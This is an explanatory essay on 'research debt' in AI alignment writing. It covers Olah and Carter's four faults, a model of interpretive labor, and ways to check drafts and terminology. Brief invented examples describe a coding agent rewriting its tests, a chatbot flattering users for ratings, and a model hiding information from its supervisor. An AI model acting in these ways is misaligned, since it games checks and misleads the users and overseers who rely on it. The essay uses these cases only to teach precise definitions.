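# Research debt as a checklist for explaining AI alignment research

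## What research debt is and what its four sources are

Research debt is the explaining and digesting that a research field has left undone and every later reader must make up for. Olah and Carter set out the idea in *Research Debt* (2017), a short essay for Distill, an online journal that Olah had founded. They wrote about research in general and used mathematics as their main example. Writers on AI alignment later adopted the term.

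The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines alignment research as work that aims to build AI systems that behave in line with human intentions and values. It adds that a shared goal, rather than a shared method, unites the field. Newcomers may therefore find that skill in one part of the field is of little use in another. Overviews also divide the field differently. *AI Alignment* separates training aligned systems from checking and governing them afterwards. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports five clusters, including theoretical foundations, the alignment of AI agents and the governance of AI, and notes that naming conventions also differ.

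The literature is also scattered. For its third annual review of technical AI safety, a label that overlaps with alignment, Arb Research went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum (a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss work) and a year of Twitter. It produced a structured list of about 800 links, which its compilers call too long to read. They left out private documents and chat servers, where a lot of discussion happens. The question post *why is so much discussion happening in private google docs*, on the related forum LessWrong, reports that private drafts on AI safety often get ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. One participant in that thread got access to a couple of important unpublished drafts only after hearing of them by accident and asking for an invitation.

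### The mountain and the loan

Olah and Carter compare reaching the research level of a subject to climbing a mountain. New researchers struggle up through everything earlier people left there, then add a few stones at the top, which makes the climb a little longer for the next person. Olah and Carter call the climb "a mountain of debt" rather than progress, because they think it could be far easier if the field built paths and staircases, by which they mean outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks. But people expect the climb to be hard and treat it as a rite of passage.

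The word "debt" comes from software. *Managing Technical Debt* recounts that the programmer Ward Cunningham proposed the idea of technical debt in 1992 to describe what a team owes after it ships code in a hurry. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler (2019) gives the example of a new feature that would take four days to add to a tidy program but takes six in a muddled one. The two extra days are the interest. Tidying the program takes five days, which is the principal. For one feature, tidying first takes nine days in total instead of six, but for three features it takes 17 days instead of 18.

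Fowler also notes that financial debt accrues interest as time passes, whereas bad code creates extra work only when somebody has to work on it. Similarly, a badly explained paper should do no harm if nobody needs it, and the papers most worth re-explaining are the ones many people have to read. A second difference matters more for research. A software team often has to deal with its own shortcuts, but an author who skips the explaining usually moves on to the next project and leaves the extra work to readers.

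### The four faults

The essay names four forms of research debt. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a reference page by Raemon on the Alignment Forum, quotes the full list.

The first source is *poor exposition*, where an important idea has no good explanation and people struggle to understand it. Olah and Carter say it persists because it is so common that nobody notices how much better explanations could be. Readers assume mediocre explanations are the best anyone can do, and treat an excellent one as a lucky accident.

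An *undigested idea* is one left in its rough first form. According to the essay, most ideas start out rough and become "radically easier" once somebody finds the right analogies, language and ways of thinking about them, so the mistake is to stop before that work is done.

*Bad abstractions and notation* are concepts, names or symbols that make an idea harder to think about than it needs to be. Olah and Carter call abstractions and notation the user interface of research, and think that fields tend to get stuck with whichever formalism came first. One of their examples is electric charge, where electrons count as negative, so adding them to an object lowers its charge. The other is the constant pi, which some mathematicians would replace with a constant twice as large because many formulas about circles would then look simpler. Neither convention is false, but each makes its subject slightly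 harder to learn and would now be very hard to change.

*Noise* is more research than anyone can read, with no easy way to filter or summarize it. The essay compares being a researcher to standing in the middle of a construction site, and gives three causes for the noise. Most work is badly explained, so a reader who wants a one-sentence summary of a paper has to struggle to get it. The easiest way to reach the few people who would care about a result is to announce it to everyone. And institutions reward researchers for publishing a lot.

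Olah and Carter also think noise is the main way experts experience research debt. They offer no data, so this is best read as a report from two experienced people, but it is plausible. An expert has already worked through the old, badly explained ideas and formed a clearer private understanding of them, so the remaining difficulty is the volume of new work. A beginner is more likely to run into the other three sources. If that is right, an expert who reviews a colleague's draft may have trouble seeing the problems it would pose for a beginner.

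### Interpretive labor and what it costs

The list rests on the idea that communicating an idea takes work, which the person explaining and the person trying to understand can divide in different ways. Olah and Carter call this work *interpretive labor*, citing a 2015 blog post by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and a 2015 book by the anthropologist David Graeber. Graeber had already used the phrase in the title of a 2012 article on violence and bureaucracy, according to LSE's list of his publications.

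Between two people it may not matter much who does the work. With many readers it matters a great deal, because the writer explains once and every reader pays separately. The essay puts this into a small model. Suppose N researchers all want to understand one another. Each spends a hours explaining their own work, and b hours understanding each of the other N − 1 people. The cost per person is then

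a + b(N − 1), or roughly a + bN.

The two quantities pull against each other: b falls as a rises, since a more careful explanation is quicker to understand. Multiplying by N gives the total for the group:

N × (a + b(N − 1)) = aN + bN(N − 1), or roughly aN + bN².

So the total time spent explaining grows in proportion to the size of the field, while the total time spent understanding grows with its square. In a made-up example, a quick write-up might take 40 hours to write and 2 hours for each colleague to understand, while a careful one might take 80 hours to write and 1 hour for each colleague to understand.

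| Researchers in the group | Hours per person, quick write-ups | Hours per person, careful write-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 89 |
| 41 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 238 | 179 |

In the group of ten, careful writing takes more time than it saves. At 41 people, careful and quick writing take the same total time, and in larger groups quick writing takes more. Quick writing can therefore serve a small field well but become a bad habit as the field grows, even if the write-ups are no worse than before.

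The model also implies a limit on how large a field can grow. If each person has 240 hours in total for writing and reading, up to 101 people can keep up with one another through quick write-ups, or 161 through careful ones. In larger groups, according to the essay, people specialize to reduce the effort of keeping up, but this fragments the field and makes it harder for people to build on each other's work.

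Olah and Carter give one real figure, which is that over 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post. They calculate that saving each reader one second saves humanity 30 hours. This is slightly generous, since 100,000 seconds is about 27.8 hours and saving 30 hours would take 108,000 readers.

Few alignment papers have that many readers, but the same arithmetic applies to smaller audiences. If a writer spends 20 extra hours on a paper and this saves each reader 10 minutes, 120 readers together save as much time as the writer spent. With 600 readers, the net saving is 80 hours. The writer still loses 20 hours, which is close to the essay's own explanation of why so few people do such work.

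Readers of research can also be AI agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a team of AI agents in which four "librarians" write a survey of earlier methods, which five research agents then use while looking for a fix to an alignment failure. Each research agent starts every round in a fresh session with only a file of notes on what it has already tried, so the survey can be read far more than five times.

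The model simplifies by assuming that everybody reads everybody else's work and that everyone's time is equally valuable. More seriously, it counts only the time of readers who finish and understand, so it registers little loss when a reader gives up after five minutes or comes away with the wrong idea. Both are probably common with difficult texts, in which case the model understates the harm done by bad explanations.

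### Why the debt is more than bad writing

Olah and Carter don't think better editors would be enough to fix research debt, because it also includes a failure to digest ideas, or at least the public version of them. Often, some people hold a much more developed form of an idea than anything in print, and they may never share it, partly because journals have no place for it.

Cunningham makes a similar point about software in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*. He used "technical debt" to mean the gap between a program, which reflects what a team understood when it wrote the code, and what the team has learned since. Many programmers took the term to mean sloppy code that somebody would clean up later. But clean code can carry a lot of debt in Cunningham's sense, and so can a well-written paper if its author has since found a better way to think about the subject and has not published it.

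The private documents of alignment researchers seem to be an example of this. According to the LessWrong post, many of the comments in them never reach the final text because the author disagrees with them or wants to keep the piece short. One researcher who replied to the post prefers to show early drafts to a few chosen critics, because they give better feedback than a crowd would and catch embarrassing mistakes in private. That is a good reason to digest ideas in a small group, but it doesn't explain why the results should stay within the group.

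How hard the debt is to repay depends on which kind it is. In the response *Research debt, double distilled*, Keer (2017), a blogger with a background in physics, grants that excellent explainers are probably rare but thinks it is very easy to improve on the current explanations. Olah and Carter warn that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it did. Both can be right. If somebody already understands the idea well, a few days of writing may be enough. If nobody does, more research is needed before there is anything good to write down.

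In practice, these faults can cause one another. An undigested idea nearly always gets a poor explanation, because its author has no good way of putting it. A bad name can also lead to a poor explanation, even of an idea that people understand well. If two groups study the same failure of AI systems under different names, a newcomer will read both sets of papers before noticing that they overlap, so the naming problem adds noise. That noise leaves researchers less time to digest ideas, which makes the next papers rougher.

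### From a field to a single text

Olah and Carter diagnose how whole fields go wrong, and they propose field-wide remedies: recognition, training and jobs for people who rework existing research so that others can understand it. They do not give writers a checklist, so anyone who wants to check a draft for the four faults has to devise their own tests.

Some of the meaning changes when these descriptions of a field become tests of a single draft. A reader of one draft can check whether it explains an idea, but not whether a good explanation exists anywhere in the literature. Noise changes even more, because it means there are too many papers, and a single paper can only add to the problem, for instance by hiding its main result or repeating earlier work without mentioning it. An author may also have no choice but to use a bad notation for which the field is responsible, so a fair test can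 require at most that the author help the reader understand it.

A test also has to be concrete enough for two people to apply it and get the same answer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies this idea to standards of evidence instead of clarity. It turns five broad norms into five yes-or-no markers, and its protocol calls for at least 30 alignment papers, with two coders for each and a report of how well they agree. In a pilot, no paper showed independent verification of its results. Alignment papers did well on openly stating their limitations but badly on setting out their uncertainty in a structured form, so a checklist with only one of these questions would have given the same papers a very different grade depending on which one it used.

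## Checking a draft for poor exposition and undigested ideas

An author can understand an idea well and still write a draft that nobody else could learn it from. A reviewer can check for poor exposition by asking whether the draft explains why the result matters, whether it gives examples, and whether it states the core argument in plain words. For every "yes", the reviewer should point to the sentence that supports it, so that a second reviewer can check the answer and dispute it if necessary.

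In *Call For Distillers* (2022), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, gives an example from his own work. He had written a post arguing that two definitions of abstractions, which are short summaries that leave out most of the detail of a complicated system, are equivalent. The first defines an abstraction as information that many parts of a system carry. The speed of a turning gear qualifies because it can be worked out from any small patch of the gear, but the motion of a single atom does not because it shows up nowhere else. The second defines an abstraction as information that still matters far away. Wentworth had the rough math about two months before the post came out, and he attributes the delay to the work of explaining it. He doubts that the explanation was much good even then, and he still had no post that explained well why the result is interesting.

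So after two months of work, the first question still had no good answer. Authors easily miss this kind of gap because after months on a project they find its purpose obvious. They also have a reason not to look for it, since time spent explaining one result delays the next.

### Four kinds of example

The question "Does it give examples?" is too easy to pass, because one typical example is enough. Issa Rice offers a stricter version in Learning Subwiki's *Examples in mathematics*, which sorts examples by whether they fit the definition and whether they appear to fit it.

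In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. Beginners often think that anything with a formula is a function. A surprising non-example is the rule that takes each fraction to its numerator. It looks like a function to them, but 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, and the rule gives 1 for the first and 2 for the second. A surprising example is the rule that outputs whether a given computer program will ever stop, which is a function even though no program can compute it in every case. Rice compares such cases to the edge cases that programmers use to test software.

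In *Exposition as science*, Rice says that most mathematics textbooks give mainly obvious examples and only sometimes a surprising non-example. Good students look for the other kinds themselves, but Rice would rather have authors spell them out so that everyone else benefits too. This also saves interpretive labor, because an author has to find a surprising case only once, while readers would each have to find it for themselves.

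The same grid works for alignment terms. Suppose a draft defines *reward hacking* as earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. The examples below are invented.

| | Fits the definition | Does not fit the definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks like reward hacking** | Obvious example: a coding agent earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, so it rewrites the tests | Surprising non-example: an agent learns to head for a green door, because the exit was always behind one in training, and keeps doing so after the exit moves |
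| **Does not look like it** | Surprising example: a chatbot earns reward from users' ratings and learns to flatter them | Obvious non-example: a coding agent fails the tests because it cannot find the bug |

The green door is a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. There was nothing wrong with the reward, and the agent earns none of it once the exit has moved, so this is not reward hacking, though a newcomer may well call it that because the agent is competently pursuing the wrong thing. The designers of the coding agent need a reward that is harder to cheat, while the designers of the maze need to move the exit around during training.

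The flattering chatbot is a useful example because a reader who has seen only the coding agent would probably not recognize it as one. The chatbot doesn't tamper with anything and may have no plan to deceive anyone.

The grid is less reliable outside mathematics because, as Learning Subwiki notes, only mathematical definitions are exact. For example, some researchers might use "reward hacking" only for tampering, which would move the chatbot to another cell. An author who can't decide where a case belongs has still learned that the draft needs a better definition.

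### Watching somebody read

Software companies test a product by watching people use it, and writers can do the same with a draft. On a video call, the reader shares their screen and thinks aloud while reading. The writer stays quiet and notes where the reader goes back, guesses or draws the wrong conclusion. The reader should come from the intended audience, because a senior researcher, for example, can only guess what would confuse new PhD students.

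Written comments are easier to get, but they cover only the problems a reader noticed, and nearly every draft gets some praise. Watching readers may also make people better writers overall. In *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?*, Schriver evaluated a method of teaching writers using readers' responses from such tests, and found that the writers improved significantly at anticipating readers' needs.

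At the end of the session, the writer should ask the reader to state the main claim, the reason for it and why it matters. *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding* (Ryba, Doubleday and colleagues, 2021) suggests that asking whether the draft was clear is much less informative. For their experiment, the researchers wrote four versions of each of three scientific abstracts, on social anxiety, solar cells and populist politics. The hardest version had 230 words and 15 acronyms, and the easiest had 110 words and no acronyms. The readers, 170 third-year science students, rated how easy each abstract was and how confident they were that they had understood it. They also answered two multiple-choice questions, on why the research was done and what its main message was.

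| Version | Ease of reading (0–100) | Confidence (0–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66 | 62 | 58% |
| Easy | 59 | 58 | 39% |
| Hard | 52 | 55 | 41% |
| Hardest | 44 | 49 | 48% |

Ryba and colleagues fitted a single trend across the four versions and concluded that accessible writing improves understanding. The easiest version did produce the most correct answers, but people who read the "easy" version got fewer answers right than those who read the hardest one, despite feeling more confident. Each version received only about 160 answers, so chance could explain some of this. Even so, a reader who says a draft was clear may not have understood it.

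### Better judgments from better wording

In a larger effort to improve real papers, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, concentrating on the title, abstract and introduction. One improved the structure and the other the sentences, and the student then checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Then 18 writing experts and 30 economists each judged ten papers, five original and five edited. None of them saw both versions of a paper or knew that any had been edited.

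The writing experts rated the edited papers 1.22 points (0.6 standard deviations) higher on an 11-point scale. The economists, who judged academic quality, rated them 0.4 points (0.2 standard deviations) higher. They also put their chance of accepting an edited paper for a conference 8.4 percentage points higher, up from about 59%, and the chance that a good journal would publish it 4.1 percentage points higher, up from 33%.

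Editing mostly helped the weaker writers. It raised the writing experts' ratings by about one standard deviation for the half of the papers that were originally worst written, and by 0.17 standard deviations for the other half, which could be chance.

These are good gains in reputation for six hours of work, and they give an alignment researcher who wants a paper accepted good reason to hire an editor. But Feld and colleagues did not set out to test whether editing helps readers understand a paper's idea. The economists typically spent four and a half minutes on a paper, and nobody tested what they had learned from it.

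The editors also had instructions to leave the content alone. That is the right rule if the only problem is poor exposition, but under it they can't fix an undigested idea, because that requires finding a better way of thinking about the subject.

### Restating an idea in other words

Someone other than the author can check whether an idea is undigested by trying to restate it without the author's vocabulary. If they can't, the author may have only suggestive phrases. Even when they succeed, the restated idea is often weaker than the original sounded.

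In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner did this for Wentworth's whole research program on abstraction. The program rests on the hypothesis that many different minds, including humans and AI systems, learn roughly the same abstractions. If so, people should find it easier to understand what happens inside an AI system and to direct it toward things they care about. Wentworth had developed the idea over several years in posts that mixed theorems, conjectures and intuitions. The reviewers split it into nine claims and wrote out full proofs of two of its theorems, which had been public for about a year and a half with only proof sketches.

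One of the two is the "telephone theorem", named after the game in which players pass a message along a line. Let M₁ be the original message and Mₙ the version that player n hears, where each player hears only the previous one. In Wentworth's version, some function fₙ(Mₙ) carries everything that Mₙ reveals about M₁, and in the limit

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

This seems to promise a compact summary that survives the journey unchanged. But the reviewers pointed out that fₙ(Mₙ) is just the probability of each possible original message, given what player n heard. In those terms, the theorem says that for large n

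P(M₁ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁).

Players far down the line would make nearly the same guesses about the original message as their neighbors. This is because information about the original can only shrink as the message moves along, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off, after which each player loses almost nothing.

Stating the theorem this way makes it easier to see what it leaves open. Wentworth had cited it as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary", meaning one with few numbers in it, but the theorem does not limit the summary's size. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem holds and the summary is as long as the original. Neighboring players also never have to agree exactly, since their guesses can keep getting closer without becoming equal.

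The reviewers also questioned whether the theory covers the cases people care about. Its theorems concern infinite distances, but a gear's speed matters to somebody a few feet away, and information about it is lost in the noise long before it reaches another galaxy. The results also depend on how one describes the system. Suppose that two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions carry information about each other, but that shared information can disappear if one instead describes the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them.

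Wentworth agreed with much of this. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made the stronger claim, and that extending the results to finite distances had been harder than he expected.

A tiny example can clarify a claim as well as a full restatement can. Another researcher questioned Wentworth about his view that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents are, because markets pass up certain gains. Abstract objections didn't persuade him. The researcher then reduced the claim to a market of two people, Alice and Bob. A trader first offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The trader then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. Together the two deals would have left each of them $2 better off. But if Alice and Bob are capable reasoners, they can agree beforehand to accept both, so the market need not pass up the gain. The problem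 was easy to see in this form, and Wentworth seems to have changed his mind during the conversation.

### Asking for the unpublished version

The second test for an undigested idea is whether experts hold a better version of it than the one in print. Outsiders can't tell from the text, so they have to ask. Wentworth had reported a proof that natural abstractions lead to a particular, well-behaved family of probability distributions. He later told reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he now thought the claim itself had an 80% chance of being false. Anyone relying on the published posts would have kept building on the result.

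Authors can check a draft by explaining the work to a colleague without looking at what they wrote. If the spoken explanation uses a different example or a different order, it is probably the more recent version, and it should go into the draft.

Wentworth argues that researchers should leave an idea rough until they know the right way to add formal detail, because a proof in the wrong framework makes work easier to defend without bringing it closer to the truth. One of the reviewers agreed that this happens, but thought that more precision would have got Wentworth to useful results sooner. A checklist can't settle this disagreement, which is partly about taste, but it can include a step where the author labels each statement as proved, conjectured or a hunch. This takes little effort and would have prevented much of the confusion here.

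The restatement test can also go wrong, because people may lack the background to restate an idea or may restate it fluently but incorrectly, so the author should check what they say. The three reviewers met Wentworth and showed him a draft. They worked carefully, but one of them later doubted that the review had been very useful, mainly because interest in the subject had faded, and wished it had been less comprehensive and had emphasized a few key points.

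### Building a paper on a few claims

Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, mainly on how AI models work internally, gives similar advice to people writing up new results. Nanda's 2025 guide to research divides a project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses, and distillation. Distillation here means compressing one's own findings into a few claims, making the evidence strong enough for a skeptic, and writing it all up. This is narrower than reworking other people's research, but many of the skills are the same.

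Nanda treats writing up a project as part of the research, because it exposes holes in the argument and missing experiments. People often say they didn't understand their project until they wrote it up. Nanda therefore tells students to start writing about a month before a conference deadline.

Nanda recommends that a paper make one to three specific claims and that everything else in it support them, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. If the author doesn't choose those sentences, what readers remember is left to chance. Nanda's method is to start with a short list of claims, get comments on it, expand it into an outline and only then write paragraphs. A list is much quicker to comment on than eight dense pages, and undigested ideas are easier to spot in it because they tend to produce bullet points that nobody else can follow.

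An author who wants a neat story may be tempted to leave out results that don't fit. Nanda warns about this and wants authors to spend a lot of time looking for flaws in their own claims. A survey or a set of loosely related negative results may have no central claim, and forcing one on it would mislead readers.

### Whether digesting an idea is already research

If digesting an idea can uncover a false claim or require new proofs, one could object that "distillation" is simply research rather than a separate activity.

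In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter think that refining an idea can be as hard as discovering it, and conclude that less skilled outsiders can't do this work. They see distillation as a kind of research, and count distillers, like theoreticians and experimentalists, as essential to a healthy research community.

Rice also wonders whether exposition and research differ much, and points to textbooks that depend on a new view of the subject. For example, Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* puts off determinants, a standard but unintuitive tool, for as long as possible. Axler had to rework the proofs of many results to do this, so writing the explanation required doing mathematics.

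However, some explanations can be improved without expertise in the subject. The editors in the economics experiment had no training in economics, but they improved the papers by spending six hours on each. Somebody checking a draft can ask whether a repair would change what the draft claims. A good editor can make a repair that wouldn't, but if a claim changes, somebody who knows the subject must check the new claim as carefully as the old one.

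### Simplifying without losing the qualifications

Editing a draft for clarity can accidentally change its claims. Suppose a draft reports that a model hid information from its supervisor in 3 of 20 simulated scenarios, and that the model was instructed in all 20 to pursue its goal at any cost. An editor shortens this to "the model hides information from its supervisor". The new sentence passes every check for poor exposition, but it will leave many readers with a false belief because it omits both the instruction and how often the behavior occurred.

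Common advice on clear writing makes this mistake more likely. The guideline the economics editors followed includes the instruction "Remove hedging", with the caveat that writers sometimes need to qualify a statement to prevent misunderstanding. Ryba and colleagues counted words such as "potentially" as a fault and put none in their easiest abstracts. Neither of their multiple-choice questions asked how certain the findings were, so a reader could answer both correctly and still be far too confident in the research.

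A writer can guard against this by listing the qualifications in the original and checking whether omitting each one would change what a reader believes or does. The writer can nearly always cut "I would argue". In the example above, both "3 of 20" and the instruction to pursue the goal at any cost have to stay, because without them a reader would expect the behavior in ordinary use.

A qualification that changes the meaning of a claim belongs in the same sentence as the claim, because many people read only a paper's abstract. Wentworth's original post on the telephone theorem had a section explaining that the agreement between neighbors need not be exact. A later summary of the project left this out, and people who read only the summary had no way of knowing it.

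## Checking a draft for bad terms and notation, and for noise

A well-explained idea can still mislead readers who attach a different meaning to one of its words. To check for bad abstractions and notation, a reviewer can go through a draft's important terms and symbols and ask whether each refers to only one thing, whether the intended readers already use it for something else, and whether the symbols suggest the right operations.

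*Research Debt* gives two examples of misleading conventions, electric charge and pi. When a sodium atom loses an electron, its charge rises from zero to +1. Students who think of charge as an amount of something expect it to fall and have to learn to flip the sign.

The complaint about pi is that it obscures fractions of a circle. Mathematicians usually measure angles in radians, in which a full turn is 2π, so a quarter turn is π/2, which looks like half of something. If we define a new constant τ (tau) as 2π, a quarter turn is τ/4 and a third of a turn is τ/3, so the fraction in the formula is also the fraction of the circle. However, the change makes the formula for a circle's area more complicated, turning πr² into τr²/2.

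Alignment papers also use notation that newcomers can misread. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, uses the symbol Aʳ when describing "attention heads", the parts of a language model that move information between words. Aʳ is a grid of numbers that describes how head number r connects each word to the others. The r is only a label, but the grid is square, so it can also be multiplied by itself. A newcomer could therefore read A² as either the grid for head 2 or a grid times itself. Labeling heads this way is common, and the survey helps readers by listing its notation in an appendix.

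### Superposition, polysemanticity and features

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing by looking inside it. This would be easier if each neuron, a unit whose activity varies with the input, stood for one concept. Many neurons don't, an observation called *polysemanticity*. For example, a single neuron in a vision model may respond to both poetry and dice. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 post by Chan, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of them, under 2%, got an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

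One possible cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own pattern of activity, and the patterns overlap. A *feature* is, very roughly, whatever inside the network corresponds to a concept.

A made-up network with two neurons shows the difference between the two terms.

| Concept in the input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
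|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dice | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cars | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the network represents only poetry and dice, neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both. But there is no superposition, and adding and subtracting the two neurons' activations separates the concepts perfectly. Once the network also represents cars, it has three concepts on two neurons. Cars then produce the same activations as a half-strength mixture of poetry and dice, and no sums or differences will separate all three. This overlap rarely causes errors if poetry and dice rarely appear together.

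So a technique that finds the right sums and differences solves only the easier problem. Chan has met researchers, some of them very senior, who proposed older techniques of this kind as solutions to superposition. Chan estimates having lost hours as a grantmaker to confusing terminology, and dozens if not hundreds of hours as a researcher to muddled concepts. Chan says most written sources distinguish the two terms clearly, so good definitions were evidently not enough to prevent the mistake.

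It is less clear how often polysemanticity occurs without superposition in practice. Chan had no demonstration of this in a real model, and thinks superposition probably explains a large share of polysemanticity. But the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes research on "incidental polysemanticity", in which concepts share neurons even though the network has enough neurons for all of them.

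"Superposition" also has an older meaning in quantum mechanics, where a particle in superposition is in a combination of states that an observer could only see separately. One of Chan's correspondents pointed out that this is closer to what interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. A reader with a physics degree may therefore be more likely than a beginner to confuse the two terms.

Authors who know the distinction can still blur it. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) correctly notes that neurons can be polysemantic when features don't overlap, but for brevity it uses "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition". By that usage, the network with only poetry and dice would be perfectly monosemantic, although both of its neurons respond to both concepts. The paper also says that two features are in superposition whenever their directions overlap. Directions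 can overlap even in a network with more dimensions than it needs, and Chan's definition wouldn't count that as superposition.

"Feature" is harder to fix because researchers disagree about what they are looking for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the lack of clarity about features one of the field's most significant open questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the word's several meanings to a genuine disagreement about the right level at which to analyze a network. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activity that predicts and causally affects the expression of a concept, and deliberately leave open what form the structure takes. Even so, the same passage of their survey first ties features to concepts that humans can interpret, then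 gives a formal definition that covers any concept, including those that people have no words for.

A reviewer can't reasonably demand that one paper settle what "feature" means. Chan doubts that anyone can settle it without experiments or at least some mathematics, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. The author can still say what the word means in their own paper and use it that way throughout.

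### The word "distillation"

"Distillation", the main word for the remedy to research debt, has the same problem. Commenters on Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* objected that distilling a liquid removes everything but the essence, whereas a good explanation of a dense proof usually adds examples, diagrams and intuitions. One preferred "pedagogy". Another thought "dilution" and "blending" were closer, because the core of an idea may fit in a few sentences that most readers can't follow. Others defended "distillation", saying that a good explainer does remove jargon and leave the main ideas. They also found "pedagogy" too broad, since it covers things like how long a lecture should run before a break. The Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page uses both words in its title.

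The more serious problem is that AI researchers already use "distillation" for training one model on the outputs of another. Arb Research's list of alignment papers for 2025 includes *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which is about training models. Someone who searches for "distillation" and "alignment" will find work that uses the word in either sense. A reader could even take "we distilled the safety literature" to mean that somebody trained a model on it.

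New terms can make this worse. When a reader complained that "distillation" had become hopelessly stretched, the designer of a course on distillation defended two more terms, "propagating" ideas and "bushwhacking" through a confusing post. These may be useful within the course, but outsiders now have to learn three terms.

### When to rename something

Replacing a bad term rarely spares readers from learning it. A student who learns τ still needs π to read nearly everything already written. If a paper gives superposition a better name, its readers have to learn the new name and connect it to the earlier work, and they gain very little if nobody else adopts it.

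Renaming works better when it takes one meaning away from an overloaded word. Sharkey and colleagues give an example involving *sparse autoencoders*, which are small networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Many papers call these patterns "features", but others now call them "latents" because "feature" has too many meanings.

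Using "latent" for a pattern a sparse autoencoder learns and "feature" for something in the model itself helps prevent false conclusions about the model. The latents depend heavily on the text used to train the autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a model has no refusal feature because one autoencoder has no refusal latent.

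A sensible rule is to rename a thing only if the old name leads readers to false conclusions, and otherwise to keep the old name and define it. A table of equivalent terms is a good compromise, because the draft can use one word consistently and still help people who know another. For a draft on interpretability, it might look like this:

| Term | Meaning in this draft | Meanings elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
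| Polysemantic neuron | Responds strongly to several unrelated concepts | Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activity affects behavior related to each concept |
| Superposition | The network represents more features than it has dimensions | In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, any overlap between two features; in physics, a combination of observable states |
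| Latent | A pattern in a sparse autoencoder's list | Often called a "feature" |
| Distillation | Reworking research to make it easier to understand | Training one model on another's outputs |

The third column matters because the terms are seldom exact equivalents, and a table that pretends otherwise will add to the confusion.

### What one author can do about noise

An author working alone can fix a bad definition but can do very little about noise. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) reports on a count of safety papers at three large machine learning conferences. A language model classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract. There were 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't include one conference that had yet to take place. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

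Reading the 999 papers from 2026 at half an hour each would take about 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. The count excludes preprints, reports and forum posts, where a large part of safety research appears. If one author decides not to publish a paper, the count falls only to 998.

The number of specialists has grown much more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. Most of the new papers come from outside this group. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a known connection to a safety organization or funder. Outside authors may well bring their own vocabulary, and if they do, noise and bad terminology will grow together.

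A fair test of a single draft is therefore only whether it wastes the time of people deciding what to read. They should be able to get its claim in one sentence. Chan's post passes because they can easily extract that sentence from its opening summary: neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when a network isn't representing more features than it has dimensions. A reader who already knows this can stop reading there.

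The author should also state in the draft what it replaces. When LessWrong changed its rules on AI writing, it added a note to the old page that links to the new rules and names the one section that still applies. Such a note takes a minute to write and saves later visitors from comparing the two documents. When a research post corrects an earlier one, its author can edit the earlier post to add a similar note.

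Before writing a new explanation, the author should check whether there is already a good one they could improve instead. Weak summaries by beginners can make the best explanation harder to find. But writers get a byline for a new post and almost no credit for fixing three paragraphs of a wiki page, so wikis are neglected. The Alignment Forum's own page on the subject, *Distillation & Pedagogy*, was last updated in August 2020.

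### Reviews and reading lists

The other remedy for noise is to help readers choose what to read. Reviews are meant to cover a whole field, while reading lists recommend a small part of it.

Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety is a good example of the first kind. It groups work by approach, gives the standard criticisms of each, and tracks ideas that didn't work out, which researchers have little reason to announce. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the work. They also say they mostly capture work that is already easy to describe, so a promising but undigested idea is likely to be missing.

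Reviews can become so long that they need filtering too. The survey by Barez and colleagues doesn't reach its conclusion until page 127. It does help readers judge the cited work by printing representative citations in orange if the work was formally published and in green if it had no peer review.

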